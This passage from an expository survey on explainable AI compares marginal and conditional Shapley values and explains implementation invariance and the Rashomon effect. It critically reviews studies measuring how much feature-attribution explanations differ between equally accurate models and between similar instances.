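Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the duplicated feature to argue for marginal values. A model that outputs $x_1$ never uses $x_2$, so a method that gives $x_2$ a share of the credit attributes the prediction to something irrelevant. They distinguish a fact about the applicant from the number entered into the program. In the world, the two incomes go together, but anyone can enter a 1 for one and a 0 for the other, and the program will return an answer. The model responds to these entries, so a method should change one entry and leave the rest as they would otherwise be. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP was the mistake, and the marginal shortcut they used to make it practical was correct.

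The conditional approach also causes trouble when one of the duplicates is legally sensitive. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a sensitive feature that is perfectly correlated with an innocuous one. Conditional values give the two the same credit. A model that uses the sensitive feature directly and a model that uses only its stand-in would get the same explanation, and an auditor could not tell which of them had the sensitive feature as an input. (One might reply that the effect on applicants is the same either way, which is true, but then the auditor is asking about the effect and not about the model.)

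The objection to marginal values is that they depend on inputs that never occur. Computing them for the two income features requires running the models on applicants who pass on one and fail on the other, and the lender has never seen such an applicant. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that when two continuous features are strongly correlated, some of the filled-in points likewise lie far from any training data, where the model is extrapolating.

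A third model, $3x_1-2x_2$, gives the same scores as the other two on all the lender's records, since it equals 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). Its marginal values for (1, 1) are 1.5 and −1. According to this explanation, passing the payslip test counted heavily against the applicant. This describes the formula correctly, but it depends on outputs such as $3$ for (1, 0) and $-2$ for (0, 1), which no real applicant has received. For similar reasons, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that explanations should use only realistic inputs, and offers two ways of estimating the values this requires. The estimation is difficult because an exact calculation needs a separate conditional distribution for every group of features.

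*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes choosing between marginal and conditional values according to the purpose of the explanation. For loan applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction, marginal values were a better guide to changing that prediction. For biologists who want to know which genes are related to an outcome, conditional values recovered more of the true features, at least when the model was a sparse linear one. Such a model tends to select one of several correlated features arbitrarily and drop the rest, and conditional values counteract this by spreading credit among them. The study got a similar benefit from marginal values by switching to a model that itself spreads weight over correlated features.

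Marginal values seem better than conditional values for measuring consistency between models, because conditional values can make it impossible to detect that the models rely on different features. But a low consistency score from marginal values should be checked, because the models may disagree only on inputs that nobody will ever submit.

### The same output for every possible input

If two models return the same output for every input, even inputs that could never occur, no experiment on their inputs can distinguish them. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call such models functionally equivalent. They require an attribution method to give such models identical attributions, which they call implementation invariance. They argue that a neural network often has more weights than it needs, so training from different starting weights can reach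 the same function with quite different final weights. They think it undesirable for explanations to vary with that difference.

Any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs satisfies this requirement automatically. This includes LIME and Kernel SHAP. Their explanations vary from run to run, but two equivalent models get the same explanation if the method draws the same random samples for both. Conditional and marginal Shapley values also satisfy the requirement. Janzing and colleagues remark that the axiom is pointless for values defined purely by the function, because the implementation cannot affect them. Methods that look inside the model can violate it.

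Gradients pass the test even though programs usually calculate them by working backwards through a network's layers. The chain rule of calculus guarantees that the intermediate steps multiply out to the same overall rate of change. DeepLift, another method that works backwards through the layers, replaces these rates with differences between the instance and a reference input. Differences need not multiply out in the same way, and the result can depend on how someone wired the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as an example:

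$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. When $x_1$ is at least 1, the two expressions are equal. When $x_1$ is less than 1, both networks output 0. The networks are therefore equivalent. For example, both output 1 when $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$.

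The reference input is (0, 0), where both networks output 0. In $f$, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 at the reference to 1 at the instance. $x_1$ contributes 3 to this change of 2, and $x_2$ contributes −1. But the output changes by only 1, so DeepLift halves both contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner sum goes from 0 to 1, with 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, and the output changes by the same amount. DeepLift therefore leaves the contributions at 2 and −1, so it explains the two networks differently even though they compute the same function.

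Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to avoid this. The method adds up the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the instance, and gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

The same problem has affected TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models and one of the most widely used tools for explaining them. One of its two variants, called "path-dependent," handles a hidden feature by following both branches wherever the tree splits on it and weighting each branch by its share of the training data at that point. Those shares depend on the order of the splits. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two trees that compute the same function of two features, one splitting first on $x_1$ and the other first on $x_2$. For one region, containing 27% of the data, their figures imply the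 following values.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_2$ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_1$ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The top feature depends on which tree one has. Filom and colleagues also chose the numbers so that the two first splits score almost equally on the usual criteria for growing a tree, so a small change in the training data could change which one is chosen. They note that lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the main factors behind the decision. Two applicants with the same data could get different main factors from two trees that make the same predictions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees in which the path-dependent values for one feature even have opposite signs. TreeSHAP's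 other variant, which was already the default when Filom and colleagues wrote, estimates marginal values and does not have this problem.

Low consistency between functionally equivalent models is thus the one case where the explanation method is clearly at fault, if the question is which inputs mattered. But implementation invariance is unsuitable for studying how a model arrives at its output, because it removes the differences in computation that such a study needs to detect.

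The exclusive-or function shows the difference. It outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An engineer can build it from simple logic gates in at least two ways:

- Circuit 1 checks whether at least one input is on, checks separately whether both are on, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is not.
- Circuit 2 checks whether only the first input is on, checks separately whether only the second is on, and outputs 1 if either is true.

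For the input (1, 0), both circuits output 1, and if all four inputs are equally likely, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4 in both. But only circuit 1 has a gate that responds when both inputs are on. If that gate always outputs 0, circuit 1 gives the wrong answer only for (1, 1). If either of circuit 2's first two gates fails in the same way, circuit 2 gives the wrong answer for (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which gate failed. An account of each circuit's steps would have to include these internal differences, which an attribution to the inputs cannot show. Trained neural networks may likewise use different internal procedures for the same task.

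### Why there are so many equally good models

Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that a data set often has several models that perform about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell very different stories about what happened.

Breiman's main illustration is linear regression with 30 variables, where the aim is to find the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and generally many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three hypothetical equations. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Each equation, he writes, "tells a different story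 about which variables are important."

These equations are illustrations, but he reports similar results from his own experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error on test data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, "each of which gave a different picture".

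Later researchers turned the idea into a definition. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is close to the best:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

$F$ is the model class, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model in the class and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. Some versions use a satisfactory reference model instead of the best one. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) note that finding the whole set is generally infeasible, so researchers train many models and keep the good ones.

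Which models are in the set depends on the model class and on how far below the best model's performance they are allowed to fall. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (*Rashomon in the Streets*, 2025) trained models to predict a car's actions from road scenes and kept those that reached at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of their tree-based models qualified, but only 32 of 116 neural networks did.

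Models in the same Rashomon set are guaranteed only to have similar accuracy on average. But Poiret and colleagues make a stronger claim than Breiman's, describing the Rashomon effect as similar predictions for the same input with different rankings of the features. Before interpreting a figure for how much explanations differ within a Rashomon set, it helps to check whether the models also made similar predictions for the instances explained.

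Correlated features are a major reason why these sets are large. Suppose an outcome is the average of two features plus random noise, with all three scaled to have a variance of 1. The best model gives each feature a weight of 0.5, and its mean squared error is 1, because it cannot predict the noise. The best model that uses only the first feature has an error of

$$1+\tfrac14(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. If they are independent, dropping one raises the error by 25%, and nobody would mistake this model for one of the best. If the correlation is 0.98, the error rises by only 1%. This model, its counterpart for the second feature and the best model overall would then all be within Breiman's margin. At that correlation, each single-feature model gives its feature a weight of 0.99. For an instance where both features are one unit above average, the marginal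 Shapley values of the three models are therefore (0.99, 0), (0, 0.99) and (0.5, 0.5).

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) support this with simulations in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They generated data from known rules, trained models on it, and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's true effect. Of the data properties they varied, correlation between features was the main cause of failure, and other kinds of complexity had little practical effect. This is indirect evidence about consistency, because they compared explanations with the true effects and not with each other. But they also found that models with nearly identical accuracy could have markedly different explanations, and when two explanations conflict, at most one can be right about the data.

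In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin also concludes from Breiman's argument that when many different models fit equally well, a good fit cannot show which one generated the data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the problem from the side of training. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning data of the same kind that it did not train on. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The duplicated income feature fits the comparison exactly. A linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ reproduces the lender's records whenever

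$$w_1+w_2=1.$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all solve it, as do infinitely many others. These solutions all fit the data equally well, so which one the model learns depends on something else, such as the starting weights or a built-in bias toward small ones.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which relying on a bad reason improves a model's predictions on the training data. Their example of this failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the label in those data, so two classifiers trained in the same way should both have used it. With underspecification, two models trained in the same way can have different faults. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary details such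 as the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, and then stress-tested them, for example on particular subgroups or altered inputs. In every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records, models with equivalent performance on ordinary test data behaved differently on the stress tests.

The same could happen to the lender. If it begins to accept applications from self-employed people, who may have a high declared income and no payslips, its records will contain the combination (1, 0) for the first time. The model that outputs $x_1$ would approve these applicants, the model that outputs $x_2$ would refuse them, and the one that calculates $3x_1-2x_2$ would give them a score of 3. Marginal Shapley values, unlike conditional ones, would have shown the difference between the models beforehand.

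*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of randomness in training neural networks and finds that their effects differ. Changing only the order of the training data, or the choice of units temporarily switched off during training, tended to produce larger Rashomon sets, but the models in them mostly agreed about individual predictions. Changing the starting weights produced smaller sets whose members disagreed more, and tended to cause the largest differences between explanations. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much those models' explanations differ.

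## How much do explanations differ between equally good models?

Two equally good models can make the same prediction for different reasons. To find out how common this is, researchers have trained many models on the same data and compared the explanations of their predictions. The results range from almost perfect agreement to almost none. Much of that range comes from differences in which models the researchers compared, what they held equal between them and how they measured similarity.

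### Tree models and linear models

Thackshanaramana covered the widest range of data, with 24 datasets on subjects including credit, medical diagnosis and criminal justice. The datasets have between 4 and 856 features. Four of the five models trained on each dataset consist of decision trees. Three of these, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, use gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The fourth is a random forest, which averages trees grown separately. The fifth model, logistic regression, is a linear model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost.

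Thackshanaramana's definition of equal predictions requires two models to give the same label to every instance in a dataset. The experiment used a weaker condition, keeping only the test instances to which all five models gave the same label, which were 68.3% of test instances on average. Five models form ten pairs, so the 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 explained instances.

The Spearman correlation between the two SHAP attributions averaged 0.572. It was below 0.5, the cut-off for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the comparisons, and below 0.3 in 18.0%. The two models only had to assign the same label, so one could give a score of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different scores. For example, the two lenders gave every applicant the same label, but the main reasons for their scores differed.

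The 35.4% also depends on the choice of models. Six of the ten pairs consist of two tree models, and the other four of a tree model and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana gives a rate of 55.6% for the mixed pairs, which implies that the overall rate would have been roughly 22% if the study had used only tree models.

The two models often disagreed about the most important features. Their sets of top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons, though most of the differing sets still overlapped. The sets shared no features in only 8.0% of comparisons, whereas two random choices of three features out of 20 would share none about 60% of the time.

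One of the datasets contains census records, and the task is to predict who has a high income. For 200 people to whom XGBoost and logistic regression gave the same label, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost's were typically marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag only logistic regression. However, the relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex, so XGBoost may rely on some of the same information.

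Another dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Thackshanaramana illustrates the problem with a defendant whom all five models labelled high-risk.

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Age | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | not listed |
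| Sex | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Race | not listed | 0.05 |

The main reason is prior convictions in one model and age in the other. Thackshanaramana gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.30 for this pair, but the listed values do not support that figure. If the unlisted feature in each column ranks last, the squared differences in rank sum to 12, and the correlation is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. At that value, the pair would not count as a substantial disagreement, although the defendant would get a different main reason depending on the model. A disagreement rate based on this cut-off can therefore miss differences that matter to the people affected.

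### Does the model class cause the difference?

The average correlation between explanations was 0.676 for two tree models and 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression, a difference that was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Thackshanaramana also tested six linear models with different training objectives and settings. Their explanations had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with each other but 0.39 to 0.47 with those of tree models.

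Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Tree models can represent interactions and linear models cannot, so a feature's Shapley value in a linear model does not depend on the other features.

Suppose an employer rates education and experience as 0, 1 or 2, and each rating is equally common. An applicant's score is education multiplied by experience, plus 1.2 for a good reference or minus 1.2 for a bad one. Good and bad references are also equally common. A tree model can learn this rule exactly. The best linear model replaces the product with education plus experience minus 1. An applicant with both top ratings and a good reference scores 5.2 under the exact rule and 4.2 under the linear one, so both models accept this applicant at any cut-off up to 4.2.

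| Shapley values | Education | Experience | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Linear approximation | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Under the exact rule, revealing education adds 1 if experience is still hidden and 2 if experience has already been revealed, for an average of 1.5. The linear model always gives education 1. The reference is therefore the least important reason in one model and the most important in the other.

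Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data whenever the true relationship contains an interaction, but the proof has a flaw. Thackshanaramana first argues that the explanations of two tree models converge because the models come to agree on nearly every prediction. But the step from matching predictions to matching explanations does not depend on the models being trees, so a tree model and a linear model that agreed as closely would also get matching explanations. This contradicts the rest of the proof.

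The employer example avoids the contradiction because its two models give different scores. If they gave the same score to every possible input, their marginal Shapley values would be identical regardless of model class. Model class matters because it limits which functions a model can compute, and therefore how closely two models' scores can match.

The differences between datasets are also weak evidence for the role of interactions. The rate of substantial disagreement was 12.3% for a banknote dataset with 4 features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856. Thackshanaramana takes this as confirmation, since more features allow more interactions. But more features also mean more tiny contributions, whose order is almost arbitrary, and Spearman's correlation gives every position in the ranking equal weight. A tree model may never use most of the 856 features, while a linear model can give each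 of them a small weight. Their rankings could then differ greatly even if no features interacted.

Another problem is that the explanation method changed with the model class. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP, with 1,000 samples, for logistic regression. Random noise was not the main issue, because the variance between repeated Kernel SHAP runs was only about a twentieth of the variance between models. But repeated runs would not reveal a systematic difference between the two methods. For example, they could use different background data, or one could explain a probability and the other its log-odds, a rescaled version of the probability. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only if the methods share such choices, and advise first checking that both explain the same output. Using the marginal variant of TreeSHAP and the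 exact formula for linear models, with the same background data for both, would have removed most of this doubt.

LIME provides a partial check because it works in the same way for every model. Thackshanaramana applied it to five of the datasets and found an average correlation of 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree and linear models, a gap of only 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME fitting a linear model to every prediction, which removes some of the difference between the two kinds of model. This is plausible, but the results also fit the suspicion about the SHAP methods. The correlation between tree models, which were always explained with the same method, hardly changed, while the correlation for mixed pairs rose sharply once both models were explained with the same method. The two gaps also come from different collections of datasets, so it is harder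 to tell how much of the reduction is due to LIME.

A separate experiment added neural networks.

| Pair of models | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural network and linear model | 0.509 | 46.9% |

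TreeSHAP works only on trees, so it cannot have caused the low correlation between neural networks and linear models. This suggests that some of the effect of model class is real. But the average correlation between two neural networks was 0.552, only slightly higher than the 0.509 between a neural network and a linear model. Training a second neural network changed the explanations almost as much as switching to another class did. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result does not fully fit the claim that model class is the main cause.

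### Training the same kind of model again

Thackshanaramana calls another experiment the study's central result. On 20 datasets, explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression models trained on the same records had an average correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of comparisons fell below 0.5. Explanations from two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the difference between model classes.

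This conclusion does not follow, because changing the seed has almost no effect on XGBoost by default. The XGBoost documentation lists the default share of both training instances and features as 1, meaning that all of them are used. According to the XGBoost tutorial on random forests, a user must lower these settings to get random selection. Thackshanaramana used default settings in the main study. If the same settings applied here, the experiment compared each model with an exact copy of itself. Pairs of logistic regressions also had a correlation of 1.000, as expected, because the usual form of logistic regression has a single best solution for a given set of records.

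Spieker and colleagues did switch on random selection of instances and features when they trained their 100 boosted-tree models on driving scenes. They measured the similarity of the models' SHAP rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical. The average was 0.32. For $m$ rankings without ties, W corresponds to an average Spearman's correlation between pairs of

$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

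which is about 0.31 here. Models from one class, trained with one program and with accuracy within 2% of each other, thus had less similar explanations on average than Thackshanaramana's tree and linear models. The data and features were different, so this doesn't show that retraining matters more than model class. It does show that the figure of 1.000 is not typical of boosted trees.

Spieker and colleagues' 32 graph neural networks, which process a scene as a network of related objects, had an average W of only 0.07, or a Spearman's correlation of about 0.04. When they counted only models that had identified the relevant object correctly, W rose to 0.40 for the tree models and 0.14 for the networks. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because unrelated rankings from $m$ models have an average W of $1/m$. W therefore tends to be higher when fewer models remain, and a scene with one correct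 model would score 1.

Spieker and colleagues found more reassuring results for the most important features, with values of about 0.6 to 0.9 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. But they calculated chance agreement from a uniform distribution, which would normally mean one half when there are two categories, "important" and "not important". Suppose two tree models name different top features out of 42. They still agree that the other 40 are not the top feature, which gives

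$$\kappa=\frac{40/42-0.5}{1-0.5}\approx0.90.$$

If this is how they calculated it, a high kappa for short lists says little about whether the models had the same main reasons.

Müller and colleagues kept their networks' predictions closer together than the other studies did. They trained 100 neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. This was nearly all of them, except on a dataset of radar signals. For each pair, they compared explanations only where the two networks gave the same label. The networks' scores were also similar, with average distances between 0.002 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

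Even so, the explanations varied widely. Measuring gradient-based explanations by straight-line distance made the networks trained on the simpler tabular data look similar, but comparing top features showed large differences in nearly every case. Perturbation methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP gave a broad range of distances, although Müller and colleagues thought these two were most likely to keep explanations somewhat consistent when a company replaces a model.

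Preliminary checks show how easily noise could have dominated the results. On the news articles, ten Kernel SHAP explanations of the same prediction by the same network were on average more than 60,000 units apart with 25 samples, more than 6 million apart with 100, and less than 1 apart with 300. Some networks needed up to twelve times as much computation as others before their explanations stabilized, so a setting that works for one network may be inadequate for another with the same design and accuracy.

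### Telling two models apart by their explanations

An earlier study had already found large differences between retrained networks, using a much stricter measure. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained models of the same design repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the rate at which training temporarily switches off parts of a network. They then trained a logistic regression to look at one attribution and identify which of two models it came from. If it succeeds with accuracy $M_{(a,b)}$ for models $a$ and $b$, the separability of their explanations is

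$$S_{(a,b)}=2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)}-0.5\bigr|.$$

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a separability of 0, while perfect identification gives 1 for both. Consistency is 1 minus the average separability over the $\alpha$ pairs compared:

$$C=1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)}S_{(a,b)}.$$

The last column of the next table reverses this calculation to show how often the logistic regression must have identified the right model.

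| Model | Task | Accuracy on the task | Consistency of SHAP | Implied identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | 94.1% | 0.94 | 53% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 83% |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 0.07 | 97% |
| ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0 | 100% |

All the models except the support vector machine are convolutional neural networks, a type often used for images. The X-ray task was to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid. The consistency of the X-ray networks fell to 0.17 with integrated gradients instead of SHAP.

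Different predictions cannot explain the result for ResNet18, because each network misclassified only about 0.6% of the digits, so two of them could disagree on at most about 1.2%. Two X-ray networks, each wrong about 24% of the time, could disagree on almost half of the images, so some of their inconsistency may come from different diagnoses. Even so, the X-ray networks scored higher for consistency than the digit networks, possibly because Watson and colleagues started them from a network already trained on other images, which would have made them more alike.

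Two explanations can be nearly identical and still have a consistency of 0. An attribution for a digit contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Suppose two networks get identical attributions except for one pixel in the corner, which always contributes 0.001 in one network and 0 in the other. The logistic regression could learn to identify the network every time from that pixel alone. Consistency would then be 0, even though the correlation between the attributions would be almost 1 and nobody could see the difference. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that could detect small changes, but this one can also detect changes far too small to matter to a user.

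Maps for three randomly chosen patients showed that the explanations from two X-ray networks differed in the background, but also in the lungs and heart, where a doctor would look.

The measure can also miss large differences, because it never compares the two models' explanations of the same instance. Suppose one model's explanations attribute its predictions entirely to income for half of the applicants and entirely to debt for the other half, and a second model's explanations do the reverse. No applicant gets the same explanation from both models. But both models produce the same collection of attributions, so the logistic regression does no better than chance, and consistency is a perfect 1. The measure is therefore a poor match for Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's definition of consistency, at least if that definition is read as requiring both models to explain the same instance.

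The high score for support vector machines calls for the same caution as the score for XGBoost. A support vector machine separates classes by the widest possible margin, and for given data and settings this problem has a single best solution, so changing the seed or the order of the data should hardly affect it. Watson and colleagues suggest that random training makes neural networks less consistent. Their support vector machines varied slightly in accuracy, so the runs were not identical, but the comparison is still largely between a method that depends on chance and one that does not.

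### Heatmaps from different image networks

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared retraining a neural network with changing its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. They wanted to know whether networks that predict human judgments can reveal which cues people use. From an existing dataset in which 25 people had rated how authentic AI-generated images looked, they used 1,367 images. They took six networks that had already learned general image features, froze them, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. For each architecture, they trained ten variants with different starting weights and different splits of the images between training and testing.

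They produced heatmaps of the important regions with LIME, Grad-CAM and pixel masking. Grad-CAM adds up the patterns detected by one of a network's last layers, weighting each by how strongly it affects the prediction. Pixel masking blanks out squares of three sizes around each pixel in turn and records how much the predicted rating falls.

| Architecture | Correlation with human ratings | Similarity of Grad-CAM maps | Overlap of top 5% of pixels (Grad-CAM) | Similarity of LIME maps |
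|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The similarity columns give the average correlation between heatmaps from variants of one architecture, and the overlap is intersection over union. These figures look far better than those of Watson and colleagues, partly because of the frozen networks. All ten variants of an architecture receive the same patterns from the frozen part and can differ only in how they weight those patterns. As Re Depaolini and Hasson note, the figures measure the stability of the small added network, not of the architecture as a whole.

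Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. For ResNet152, Grad-CAM stretches a grid of 49 values over an image of about 50,000 pixels, so neighbouring pixels have similar values and small differences in position barely lower the correlation. The overlap of the top 5% is a stricter test, and it was only 0.41 for DenseNet161.

Explanations were much less similar between architectures. Grad-CAM maps had low to moderate positive correlations among four of the architectures, while the two VGG networks produced different maps from the rest. LIME's correlations were low overall. Pixel masking's correlations were close to zero on average, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Similarity varied widely across images, and in some images all architectures highlighted similar regions.

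But these networks were not equally good. Their average errors ranged from 7.1 to 9.9 points on a 100-point scale, and Re Depaolini and Hasson did not limit the comparison to images on which the predictions matched. The VGG networks also seem to have learned to detect image quality rather than authenticity. People's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict one by detecting the other. When Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity, while those of the other four had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' heatmaps should therefore differ from those of the other four.

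The near-zero result for pixel masking also lacks a baseline, because Re Depaolini and Hasson did not compare variants of the same architecture. Masking took so much computation that they used only one variant of each. For Grad-CAM, they averaged the maps of all ten variants before comparing architectures, which removes much of the variation from retraining. Pixel-masking maps might therefore differ almost as much between two variants of one architecture as between two architectures.

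### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

| Study | Models | What was equal | Measure | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thackshanaramana | Four tree models and logistic regression | Label of the instance | Spearman's correlation | 0.676 between tree models, 0.415 between tree and linear models |
| Re Depaolini and Hasson | Six image architectures, ten variants each | Task only; accuracy varied | Correlation between heatmaps | 0.78–0.99 within an architecture (Grad-CAM), generally weak between architectures |
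| Watson and colleagues | Retrained models of the same design | Similar accuracy | 1 minus average separability | 0.94 for support vector machines, 0.33 for X-ray networks, 0 for ResNet18 |
| Müller and colleagues | Networks with different starting weights | Label of the instance, with very similar scores | Distance and overlap of top features | From small to large differences, depending on the measure |
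| Spieker and colleagues | 100 boosted-tree models and 32 graph neural networks | Performance within 5% of the best | Kendall's W | 0.32 for tree models, 0.07 for networks |

The measures have different scales. Watson and colleagues' 0.33 means that a classifier could identify the right network 83% of the time, while a Spearman correlation of 0.33 means that two rankings are weakly similar, and neither figure can be converted into the other. The same measure can also behave differently on different data. A correlation over thousands of neighbouring pixels depends on how smooth the heatmap is, while one over four features can change greatly when two of them swap ranks.

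The studies also differed in what they changed between models. New starting weights, a new selection of training records, a new architecture and a new model class can each produce a different model, but they allow different amounts of change. Freezing the network limits the change, and a training method with no random step eliminates it. A figure for "retraining" therefore means little unless the reader knows what could change between runs.

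Comparisons within a study are safer. Thackshanaramana found that explanations differed more between two neural networks than between two tree models, and so did Spieker and colleagues. Neither comparison is clean. Spieker and colleagues, for example, gave their networks and tree models different descriptions of the same scenes. But both results suggest that retraining a neural network is likely to change its explanations more than retraining a tree model would, even if accuracy stays the same.

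## Why do explanations change between similar instances?

Explanations of the same model can differ between similar instances. Suppose a bank refuses two applicants whose incomes differ by €10, and its software gives existing debt as the main reason for one refusal and low savings for the other. The model may treat the two applicants differently, the explanation method may turn a trivial difference into a large one, or the method may have drawn different random samples. A stability score alone does not show which of these caused the difference.

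### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that researchers still use. It searches a small neighbourhood of an instance for the neighbour whose explanation differs most in proportion to its distance:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

$E(f,x)$ is again the explanation for model $f$ and instance $x$, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. An estimate of 5 means that moving the instance by 0.01 can change its attribution by up to 0.05. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if some fixed number limits this ratio, and the estimate is local because it covers only neighbours within a distance $\epsilon$. A program can test only some of these neighbours, so it may miss the one with the largest ratio and report too low a value.

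This version makes little sense for data such as a count of prior convictions, which nobody can change by 0.01. For discrete data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the neighbours from the dataset $X$ itself:

$$\tilde L_X(x)=\max_{x'\in X,\;0<\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

This is easy to calculate but weaker, because it finds only instabilities that happen to separate two recorded instances.

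A 2018 study tested seven methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients. Adding slight noise to a handwritten digit barely changed a network's predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, and in some cases dramatically. The study also found an altered version of a dog photograph that looks almost identical to the original. The network gave the two images probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for the same breed, yet their gradient maps were very different. Methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than those based on gradients.

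They also warned that no single value of the estimate is ideal. One reason is that it depends on the scale of the attributions, so halving every number in an explanation halves the estimate without changing what a reader learns. Relative input stability removes this dependence by comparing proportional changes:

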